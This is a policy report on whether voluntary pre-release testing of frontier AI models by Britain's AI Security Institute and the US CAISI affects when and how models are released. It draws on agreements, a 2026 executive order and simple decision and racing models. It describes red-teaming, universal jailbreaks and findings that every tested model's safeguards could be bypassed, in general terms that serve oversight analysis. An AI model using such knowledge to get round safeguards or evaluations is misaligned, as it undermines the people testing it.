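# Whether voluntary government testing of frontier AI models affects when and how they are released

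## What government testing of AI models is, and what affecting a release would mean

In government testing of frontier AI models, a state body examines a company's newest AI model, often before the public can use it, and reports its findings to the company and the rest of government. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all been examples. In the United States and the United Kingdom, companies take part by voluntary agreement, and no law requires them to hand over a model. It is therefore an open question whether testing changes when and how models are released, or whether they would have come out on the same day and in the same form without it.

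### The two institutes

The British tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. The institute says that working closely with AI companies lets it support their "safety-related decisions", but the government limited its role from the start. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and will not be responsible for release decisions. The department hoped the institute would help governments and companies make better-informed decisions and give early warning of the worst risks. It argued for a state tester because the companies that built the most advanced systems ran most of the evaluations in-house, where nobody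 outside could verify the results, and because only governments have the sensitive knowledge that national-security tests require.

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), judged that its core function stayed largely the same. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*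 (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the unit's new name, but this report uses CAISI. The unit's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

UK AISI and CAISI test models and have published some of the data, but they set no standard that a model must meet before it goes on sale. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and also sets national safety standards.

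In 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and Britain hosted the first major AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute had begun testing models before release. That August Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US agreements. NIST described these as a framework for access to major new models before and after release (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, 2024), and Jackson noted that they were not legally binding (*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, and the US government announced the same day that it had renegotiated the two older agreements.

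Testing arrangements have become less settled since then. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

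### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and code, then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Internal testing overlaps with this training. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Business Standard, 2026) describes companies that run evaluations throughout development so they can correct weaknesses before launch. They use automated test sets and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's defences. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as it did in 2023, when the British government complained about it.

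Many developers tie these tests to a safety framework, their own written policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or limits on release. A framework might require stronger filters before the company sells a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

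Outside testers usually start when the developer has a nearly finished model. They may get a snapshot, which is a copy of the model saved at one stage of its development. UK AISI's published work from November 2025, for example, includes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The released version can differ from the snapshot, and the developer may still be adding filters during testing. After the testers report back, the company decides about the release, considering their results, its own results, its framework and its commercial plans.

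A developer can also choose a staged release, giving the model to a few users first and to more users later. The first users may be trusted partners, which are organisations selected to get access before the general public. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model. This report covers the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and sometimes describes what outside testers did. Testing can continue after release, since both institutes also examine models that are already public.

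### What the testers do

The testers measure what a model can do and how hard it is to make it comply with requests it should refuse. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. UK AISI tests for these risks and others, such as loss of human control over a system.

Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. They also make the model's capabilities harder to measure, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

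The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the main testing methods. In the least demanding, testers ask the model a large set of questions on a subject such as chemistry, and a second AI model grades the answers against rubrics written by human experts. Agent evaluations are more demanding. The testers connect the model to software tools and set it a task of many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a target computer system and find a hidden item. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model in an open-ended way. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

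How much of this testing a model gets depends on the time available. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of tests. The first was automated and took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying results led to the second, one to two weeks of partly manual work. A large jump in capability would call for the third, full expert red-teaming that could last several weeks. The institute called this an ideal end state and named tight timelines before release as a key challenge. A tester with ten days before launch can run the first tier and perhaps part of the second. By the institute's own account, those tests were the least likely to show the full extent of a model's capabilities.

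Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer. In December 2025 the UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that safeguards were improving but that every system UK AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. If so, no model simply passes. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker would need, and someone then has to judge whether that is enough. UK AISI has said the science is too young for its tests to certify a system as safe, which leaves that judgement to the company.

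### Four things a test could change

The most visible effect would be a change in the release date. A company might postpone a launch because testers found a flaw, or only because the testing was unfinished. The second kind of delay does little for safety unless somebody uses the time, for example to fix software that the model could attack.

A test could also change who gets access. The developer might launch the model on schedule but only to trusted partners, or release it to everyone while reserving its strongest cyber abilities for vetted users.

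Changes to the safeguards are harder to see from outside. A company might release a model on the planned day, to the planned users, but with a filter that now blocks an attack the testers discovered. This counts as an effect on how the company released the model. How much the filter helps depends on how easily an attacker can find another way around the safeguards.

Finally, a test could determine whether a company releases the model at all. The company might cancel it, or hold it back until a successor makes it obsolete.

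One finding can have several of these effects at once. For example, a new filter takes time to build, which may delay the release. Each effect still needs its own evidence, and official claims for testing are much more definite about safeguards than about the rest. In 2024 NIST said its institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, and in 2026 it wrote of "voluntary product improvements". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that UK AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and also helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". None of these statements names a release that a government test postponed, narrowed or stopped.

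### The counterfactual effect

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June. On 25 May government testers report a universal jailbreak, and the company launches on 10 June with a fix. The test caused the nine-day delay and the fix if nobody else would have found the jailbreak before launch. If the company's own red team had already found it on 24 May, the launch would have slipped anyway and the government test changed nothing. The public record could be the same in both cases.

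They differ in their counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to a release and what would have happened without the government test. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so it has to be inferred from indirect evidence, which is thin for AI releases. Companies rarely publish planned release dates, so an outsider in the example would see a model appear on 10 June and have no reason to suspect a delay. Government tests also often run alongside internal tests that look for the same dangers, and UK AISI describes outside evaluations as a complement to the developer's own.

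Much of the remaining evidence is private. The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025 but had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In May 2026, the US government did not disclose the details of its agreements or any controls it expected to follow from test results, according to the article *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

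Even the published facts can be ambiguous. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased". Testing may have kept dangerous models off the market, but the unreleased models could just as easily have been waiting for their scheduled launch, or their developers may never have meant to sell them.

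Testing can also have more effect than it appears to. A company that expects government testing may strengthen its filters beforehand. The testers then find little and the company changes nothing afterwards, even though the prospect of the test had an effect. The AI Security Institute makes this sort of claim when it calls independent evaluations a critical part of "incentivising best efforts at improving safety". The claim is plausible but very difficult to check.

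Comparing models that governments tested with models they did not test provides only weak evidence of whether testing affects releases. UK AISI has concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and developers have their own reasons to be careful with those systems. If the tested models came out later or with stronger safeguards, their greater capability might fully explain the difference. Narrower evidence is more useful: an attack that worked before the testers reported it and failed afterwards, a launch plan recorded before the test began, or a company's account of why it changed course, though the company's interests may bias that account.

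Critics of voluntary testing say it reassures the public without changing when or how companies release their models. Defenders say it leads companies to fix flaws and informs their release decisions.

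## When a test result can change a company's decision

The critics' argument begins with who decides. It has four premises:

1. The government tester cannot block a release or attach conditions to it.
2. The company controls which version of the model the tester sees, and when.
3. Delay is costly while rivals are shipping, so the company has a strong reason to launch whatever the tester reports.
4. Testers publish few of their results, so customers and lawmakers seldom learn that a company launched against a warning.

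The critics conclude that testing lends a company some of the government's credibility and leaves its decisions as they were.

### Who makes the argument, and where it is weakest

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, published *Safety first?* (2024) when UK AISI was about six months old, after speaking to dozens of people who work on evaluations. It argued that testing is meaningful only if the law also lets somebody stop a sale. It compared Britain's arrangement to testing a new drug by standards that the manufacturer alone had set, with a regulator who could not refuse approval. It added that a company can alter a model after testing, so the results may reveal little about the product that reaches the public. In July 2026 the institute praised UK AISI's technical capacity as world-class but still found a gap between identifying risks and preventing them, according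 to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, doubted the voluntary approach within weeks of the first US agreements. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. Two other critics spoke to the Associated Press in late 2026. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also test their own models and hire their own outside evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that leaving the government's role unclear weakens independent checks. He also wanted officials to explain decisions of such public consequence openly.

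*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, values UK AISI's work highly but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Such disagreements matter most to the critics, because a company that agrees with the tester that a model is dangerous does not need to be forced to act.

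The claim about credibility is easier to dispute because UK AISI does not certify any model as safe. Buyers may still treat its tests as endorsements. Lisa Falzone, who runs a security-screening company, says in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) that even a voluntary federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal" when businesses choose a supplier.

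In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that people who cannot see the criteria, the evaluators or the results will suspect that a company got its approval through political connections. If he is right, secret testing gives the company less credibility than the other critics fear. It also leaves the public with no better idea of whether the model is safe.

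The critics' argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises show that a company is free to ignore a test result, but whether it will depends on what it stands to lose by launching a flawed model, which the argument leaves out. Similarly, a doctor cannot force a patient to take a medicine, but most patients still want the diagnosis and many act on it.

### The defenders' case

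Defenders of voluntary testing argue that it serves the company's own interest. A developer whose model helps somebody break into a hospital network faces lawsuits, lost customers and angry legislators, so it would rather hear about the weakness beforehand. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, calls this the strongest case for testing, and points to CAISI's statement that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities the companies later patched. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, though they think its reliance on company goodwill is risky. This kind of testing doesn't require anyone to have the power to stop a launch. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described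 the process to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the developer decides on release.

Defenders also say that governments know things companies do not. An AI company can hire biologists and hackers, but it has no access to what an intelligence service knows about a hostile state's weapons programme. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology built its case for a state tester on this point. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute, gave a different reason in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." His remark supports having an outside tester, but critics could quote it too, because it does not settle whether that tester should be able to fail a model.

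The most disputed claim is that compulsory testing would make companies less candid. Developers now often hand over models with the safeguards removed. A company that feared the tester could use the findings to ban its model might have its lawyers review everything and hand over only what the law required. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI safety but says UK AISI should not become the regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a similar case in February 2026, telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that UK AISI had unmatched access to unreleased models and that he had seen no reason to reform its design (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

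The claim about candour is a prediction about how companies would behave under a law that neither country has. The critics can reasonably reply that goodwill can also fail, and that candour under a voluntary agreement is of little use when a company or its government decides not to share. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, and the institute went 17 days without its usual access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

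### The objection that testing slows innovation

Others oppose pre-release oversight because they expect it to change too much. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that it could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao reports. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, accepted reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks" but feared a bloated bureaucracy. Delay can also harm the public. If a new model finds software flaws faster than the old one, defenders of hospitals and power grids must work without it until it is released.

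Castro's worry that testing slows releases and the critics' conclusion that it never affects them could both be right about the same launch, though they seem to contradict each other. If a company waited three weeks for the government's report and then ignored the findings, the review would delay the release without making the model safer.

### A test as a piece of information

In decision theory, the value of information is what a decision-maker gains, on average, by choosing after seeing a result instead of before. Even an accurate result has no value for a choice that would be the same whatever the result. A test can therefore change a release only if at least one possible result would lead the company to act differently.

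For a launch the rule can be very simple. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, L the loss to the company if the flawed model ships, and C the cost of a delay long enough to fix the flaw. The company delays if

p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L, if p is greater than C/L. That ratio is the company's threshold. The rule assumes that the delay always fixes the flaw and that the company cares only about its average loss. A start-up that one scandal could bankrupt would be more cautious than this.

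The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose 5% of new models have a serious flaw. The government's test catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. The delay costs $300 million.

Among 1,000 such models, 50 would have a flaw, and the test would catch 40 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 95 of the 950 sound models. Of the 135 models that set off an alarm, 40 would have a flaw, so an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 30%. The other 865 models would get a clean result, but 10 of them would have a flaw, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.2%.

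What anyone should do with those numbers depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss if the flaw ships | Threshold | With no test (5%) | After an alarm (30%) | After a clean result (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion, to the company | 60% | launch | launch | launch |
| $2 billion, to the company | 15% | launch | delay | launch |
| $10 billion, to the public | 3% | delay | delay | launch |

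A company that would lose $0.5 billion launches whatever the test result, because even after an alarm its expected loss is about $150 million, half the cost of waiting. The critics are right about this company, which can cooperate with the testers and read their report without delaying its launch.

A company that would lose $2 billion by releasing a flawed model behaves as the defenders expect. It would launch if there were no test, but it waits if a test raises an alarm. No law is needed, because the test saves the company money. Without the test, its average loss is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. With the test, it pays for a delay in 13.5% of cases and loses $2 billion to a missed flaw in 1%, an average of about $60 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $40 million for the test.

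The last row shows the decision from the public's point of view. A flaw that costs the company $2 billion might cost everyone together $10 billion, because the victims of a cyberattack bear losses that the developer never pays for. With that much at stake, society would wait by default, and a clean test result would bring the launch forward. Castro overlooks the possibility that a good test speeds up innovation when the alternative is waiting.

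The second and third rows also show the same decisions after the test, which are to delay after an alarm and launch after a clean result. The company cares about only a fifth of the public's loss, but with the test it makes the choice the public would want. In this example, an alarm changes the decision of any company whose own loss is between about $1 billion and $6 billion. Below $1 billion, the company launches whatever the result. Above $6 billion, it would wait without a test, but would launch after a clean result unless its loss were more than about $26 billion.

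A delay may cost the public more than the company's $300 million, as Castro would argue. Suppose a month without the model costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits. The public's threshold then rises to 10%, so it would no longer wait by default, but it would still want a delay after an alarm. Launching after an alarm would be the better choice only if the delay cost the public almost $3 billion or more.

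Any launch delay caused by the test itself is a separate cost. If the $300 million represents a 30-day delay at $10 million a day, a test worth $40 million to the company stops being worthwhile when it delays the launch by more than four days. Krishna's "few weeks" would be too long for this company unless the testing took place during its own final preparations.

### What gives a result more or less influence

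Whether a test changes a company's decision depends heavily on its accuracy. If false alarms rise from 10% to 30% in the example, an alarm raises the chance of a flaw only to about 12%. The company with $2 billion at stake then launches anyway, and the test no longer affects the release date. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex. Such doubts are good reasons to discount an alarm, even if they also suit a company that wants to launch.

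A working jailbreak is harder to discount because the testers can show the company the attack and its engineers can repeat it. Nobody has to guess whether the flaw exists, so the company compares the loss directly with the cost of the delay, and even the one with $0.5 billion at stake would wait. But UK AISI has found some way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a company learns little from hearing about one more jailbreak and may put the loss from it close to zero. It would learn more from hearing that this attack took an afternoon when the last one took weeks.

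A company needs much less evidence to justify a cheap fix than a long delay. Suppose a new filter costs $40 million and the company's engineers can add it without moving the launch. For the company with $0.5 billion at stake, the threshold falls from 60% to 8%, so an alarm too weak to postpone the launch can still be enough to get the filter built. Government tests should therefore change safeguards much more often than they change release dates, and an outsider who looks only at dates will underestimate the tests' effect.

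A government alarm may not delay a release if the company has already run its own tests. Suppose its red team ran an equally accurate test first and got a clean result. The chance of a flaw is then 1.2%, and a government alarm raises it to only about 9%, still below the company's 15% threshold, so the company launches. If the red team had raised an alarm instead, a clean government result would lower the chance from 30% to the same 9%, and a company that was about to delay would launch. In that case, the government test would speed up a release that the public, with its 3% threshold, would still want to delay.

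This calculation treats the two tests' errors as unrelated. If both teams use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the government's test adds less and will seldom change a decision. If the government's testers check for something the company cannot check for at all, the company's clean result is no reason to doubt what they find. The defenders' point about secret expertise is therefore central to their case.

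A test result that arrives after a model's launch cannot change the release date, even if it reveals a disastrous flaw. It may still lead the company to add a filter, cut off some users or handle the next model differently. Such later decisions are one reason Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) objects to relying on a single laboratory check before release.

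A result that arrives just before the launch has a milder form of the same problem. TechTarget notes that companies plan launches months ahead around product releases and customers' schedules. Moving the date costs little in March but a great deal on the last day of May, after the company has briefed its customers and booked its computing capacity. C rises as the launch approaches, and the threshold rises with it. A company that decides when testers get the model therefore also influences how strong their evidence has to be. It can do this without bad intent, by sending testers the model when it is nearly finished.

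Testing can also change L, the loss the company expects. A company that launches after a government warning will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have known. If the warning may come out in court or in a parliamentary inquiry, the expected loss from ignoring it grows. A warning that stays classified adds much less to that loss than one the company's customers can read. A clean result may shrink the expected loss, because the company can point to it when something goes wrong. Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for damage if the government had approved its model. If the developer would not be liable, a clean result would make it more willing to release the model than the evidence justifies, and testing could leave the public worse off.

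Compulsory testing could also fail to influence a decision. Suppose a regulator can block releases and uses the public's 3% threshold, but companies become so guarded that the test catches only 40% of flaws. A clean result then leaves about a 3.4% chance of a flaw, so the regulator would hold the model back whatever the result. Castro's fear would have come true because the regulator had power and poor information. These numbers are invented, like the others, but the example shows why the dispute about candour matters to both sides.

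### Agreements under the threat of regulation

The government can threaten a company with regulation as well as give it information. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, examines how such a threat could lead a polluting firm to promise to cut emissions when no law requires it. In their model, a regulator and a firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will remove. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a requirement, with a probability that both sides know.

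The firm accepts any voluntary deal that costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by the chance that it passes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a testing law would cost an AI company $400 million per release and has a 20% chance of passing. The company will accept voluntary measures that cost up to $80 million, so it will reject a delay that costs $300 million. If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the limit becomes $320 million and the company will accept the delay.

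Both sides can gain from a deal. The firm spends less by meeting the target in its own way than by following detailed rules, and the government avoids the expense of making and enforcing a law. Segerson and Miceli found that a deal could protect the environment better or worse than legislation would, depending on how serious the threat of legislation is and who has the stronger bargaining position. If the threat is weak and the firm's position is strong, the agreement may achieve very little. If the government offers subsidies instead of a threat, the outcome also depends on the cost of raising public money.

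Some supporters of voluntary testing offer companies this bargain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues that sharing models with CAISI would help companies avoid a popular backlash and perhaps escape "more onerous, formal requirements". This is a sound reason for a company to take part, but it also gives critics reason for suspicion, because a company that ignores its test results gets the same protection as long as the legislature does not find out.

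The model depends on a believable threat, and in the United States the threat of licensing looks weak. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 bars officials from using its framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to TechTarget. Congress could still pass a law, and the government can pressure companies in other ways, including through the export controls it used against Anthropic that summer.

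Britain's threat to make testing compulsory grew over the same year. In February, Narayan saw no case for reforming UK AISI. By August he said the government would consider regulation to force testing if circumstances changed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. If Segerson and Miceli's reasoning applies here, companies should have become more accommodating to British testers that autumn. This is almost impossible to check, because pressure from the White House was restricting British access in the same months.

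The Commons committee also observes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a company might prefer to launch late there, or not at all, and would then lose only British sales. Narayan acknowledged this weakness in October, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

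The model also treats the industry as one firm, whereas several AI companies compete. If good behaviour by most of them prevents a law, a company that ignores its testers avoids the law too, without giving anything up. Each company then has a reason to leave the good behaviour to the others.

The most serious difficulty is that an AI company under a testing agreement promises access to its model, not changes to it. The company can keep that promise and still release the model with every flaw the testers found. The firm Segerson and Miceli describe agrees to remove a certain amount of pollution, and somebody can measure whether it did. A threat of regulation may therefore lead to a lot of AI testing but few changes to releases, unless lawmakers judge companies by what they do with the results.

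### Racing between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the critics' third premise, that delaying a release puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would ruin everyone.

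The model also includes what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity, which is how much the teams mind losing to one another. For simplicity, they give every team the same enmity towards every other. The scale runs from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly more than 0.2 less safety than the leader. The follower gains from this if the leader chooses a lot of safety, but if the leader chooses less, overtaking would be so risky that the follower prefers to come second. The highest safety level at which the follower stays behind is the lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, that level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it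 is 0.4, and if the lead also grows to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken. So a company can act on a tester's warning if it has a comfortable lead over a rival it does not hate, but not if the race is close.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is an argument against the demand that governments publish their results, because rivals can see from a published capability score how far behind they are. Results about safeguards would reveal less about this gap, so a government could publish how easily a model's filters fail while withholding its capability scores.

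Several of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic for an ordinary release. It assumes a single race with one prize, but AI companies sell competing products side by side and release new ones within months, so a late launch loses some customers rather than the whole market. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts the reckless team no more than anyone else, whereas in a real scandal the company that released the flawed product suffers most. Some safety work also doesn't delay the launch, such as a filter that engineers build during other preparations. The model fits better when a company believes that the first developer to reach some level of AI will stay ahead permanently, because such a company would consider even a short delay extremely damaging.

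Competition affects the earlier calculation through C, the cost of delay. Suppose that $200 million of the $300 million cost comes from customers who leave for a rival. If an alarm led every developer with the same flaw to wait, those customers would have no rival to switch to, and the cost would fall to $100 million. The threshold for the company with $0.5 billion at stake would drop from 60% to 20%. The 30% probability after an alarm would now be enough to make it delay, although neither the test nor the company's own loss had changed. A voluntary agreement cannot guarantee that the others wait. Five large American developers had signed agreements with the US government by May 2026, but any of them, or the Chinese developers whose freely downloadable models worried the Commons committee, could still launch while a competitor was fixing a flaw.

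## What the agreements and orders allow the government to do

Under voluntary testing in the United States and Britain, officials get access to an AI model and some time to test it. Since June 2026, officials in the United States also get a role in choosing the model's first users. No public document on voluntary testing in either country lets officials block or postpone a model's release. The detailed terms are harder to establish because governments and companies have not published several of the texts, which are known only from press releases, accounts of private briefings and documents from a lawsuit.

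### The agreements with CAISI

The main public account of CAISI's agreements with the five developers is a NIST press release from May 2026. In it, NIST said that the two older agreements now reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan.

According to that release, the agreements cover research and the evaluation of models before and after they become public, often in versions with reduced safeguards. CAISI may test in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes. Classified testing lends some support to the defenders' claim that a government can look for things a company cannot, because testers can hardly use an intelligence agency's knowledge of a foreign weapons programme on a company's own computers.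 But findings that draw on classified information will probably be kept from the public, including the company's customers.

The 2024 agreements concerned major new models, but NIST's announcements do not let CAISI decide which models are major or when each is ready for testing. The May release also contains no minimum testing period, no duty on the company to respond to findings, no commitment to publish results and no power to delay a launch. NIST said only that the drafters had left enough flexibility to keep up with advances in AI. The private texts may be more specific. But Jackson described the 2024 agreements as not legally binding, and if that is still true, CAISI could not enforce even a firm promise of four weeks' notice in court.

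### UK AISI's position

UK AISI has no legal right to a model either. It tests what companies choose to send, at the stage they choose to send it. The government's 2023 founding paper, still the best public guide to the institute's role, states that the institute is not responsible for release decisions. The British position is clearer than the American one on this point.

Under these terms, Britain gained the access to unreleased models that Narayan praised in Parliament, but it had no law to invoke when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models.

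### The order of 2 June 2026

The American executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the only important text that is public in full. Section 3 deals with frontier models. President Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. They had 60 days to complete it, and their only obligation to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, was to consult it. The order does not mention CAISI, although a month earlier NIST had called it industry's main point of contact for testing.

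Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, who may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

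Clause (b) asks officials to design a voluntary framework. Developers "would be able to", but would not have to, ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose trusted partners. The access lasts "up to 30 days", with no minimum, so a company could hand over its model on a Friday, release it on the Monday and still comply with the order. Officials must also accept conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which protect the company and make officials less likely to publish what they find.

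The 30 days run up to the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which is often earlier than the public release date. News reports tended to blur the two dates. The Associated Press story in Newsday, for example, described vetting for up to a month before public release. If a developer planned to give its model to 20 banks and utilities on 1 July and to everybody else on 1 August, the government could have it under the order from 1 June, two months before the public. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so the developer could also make it very short.

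The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reads the clause in much the same way, explaining that the order envisages a release to selected partners after the access period rather than an immediate broad release. If companies go along with this, a score above the benchmark's threshold will lead to a staged release, so the benchmark will affect how they release a model. The order attaches no consequence to anything else the testers learn in the 30 days. Even if they found that the model's safeguards fail within an hour, clause (b) would not change the developer's release plans.

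The rest of the order suggests that release is staged to give defenders some time to use a model that is very good at hacking before attackers can get it. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches. Giving defenders this head start is a sensible reason to delay public release even if the model passes every test, and it makes the order at least as much a plan for cyber defence as a system for checking models.

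Clause (c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not remove their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, so they may still be able to intervene in releases. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its authority over exports, to issue a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models.

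Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose review took 45 days could not sue over the missed 30-day limit, and a member of the public could not sue because they believed the review was a sham.

Still, a tester who got the full 30 days could finish the automated and partly manual tests in UK AISI's 2024 scheme and perhaps begin the expert red-teaming.

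### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). In May Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Less than two weeks later he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) fairly describes this version as friendlier to business.

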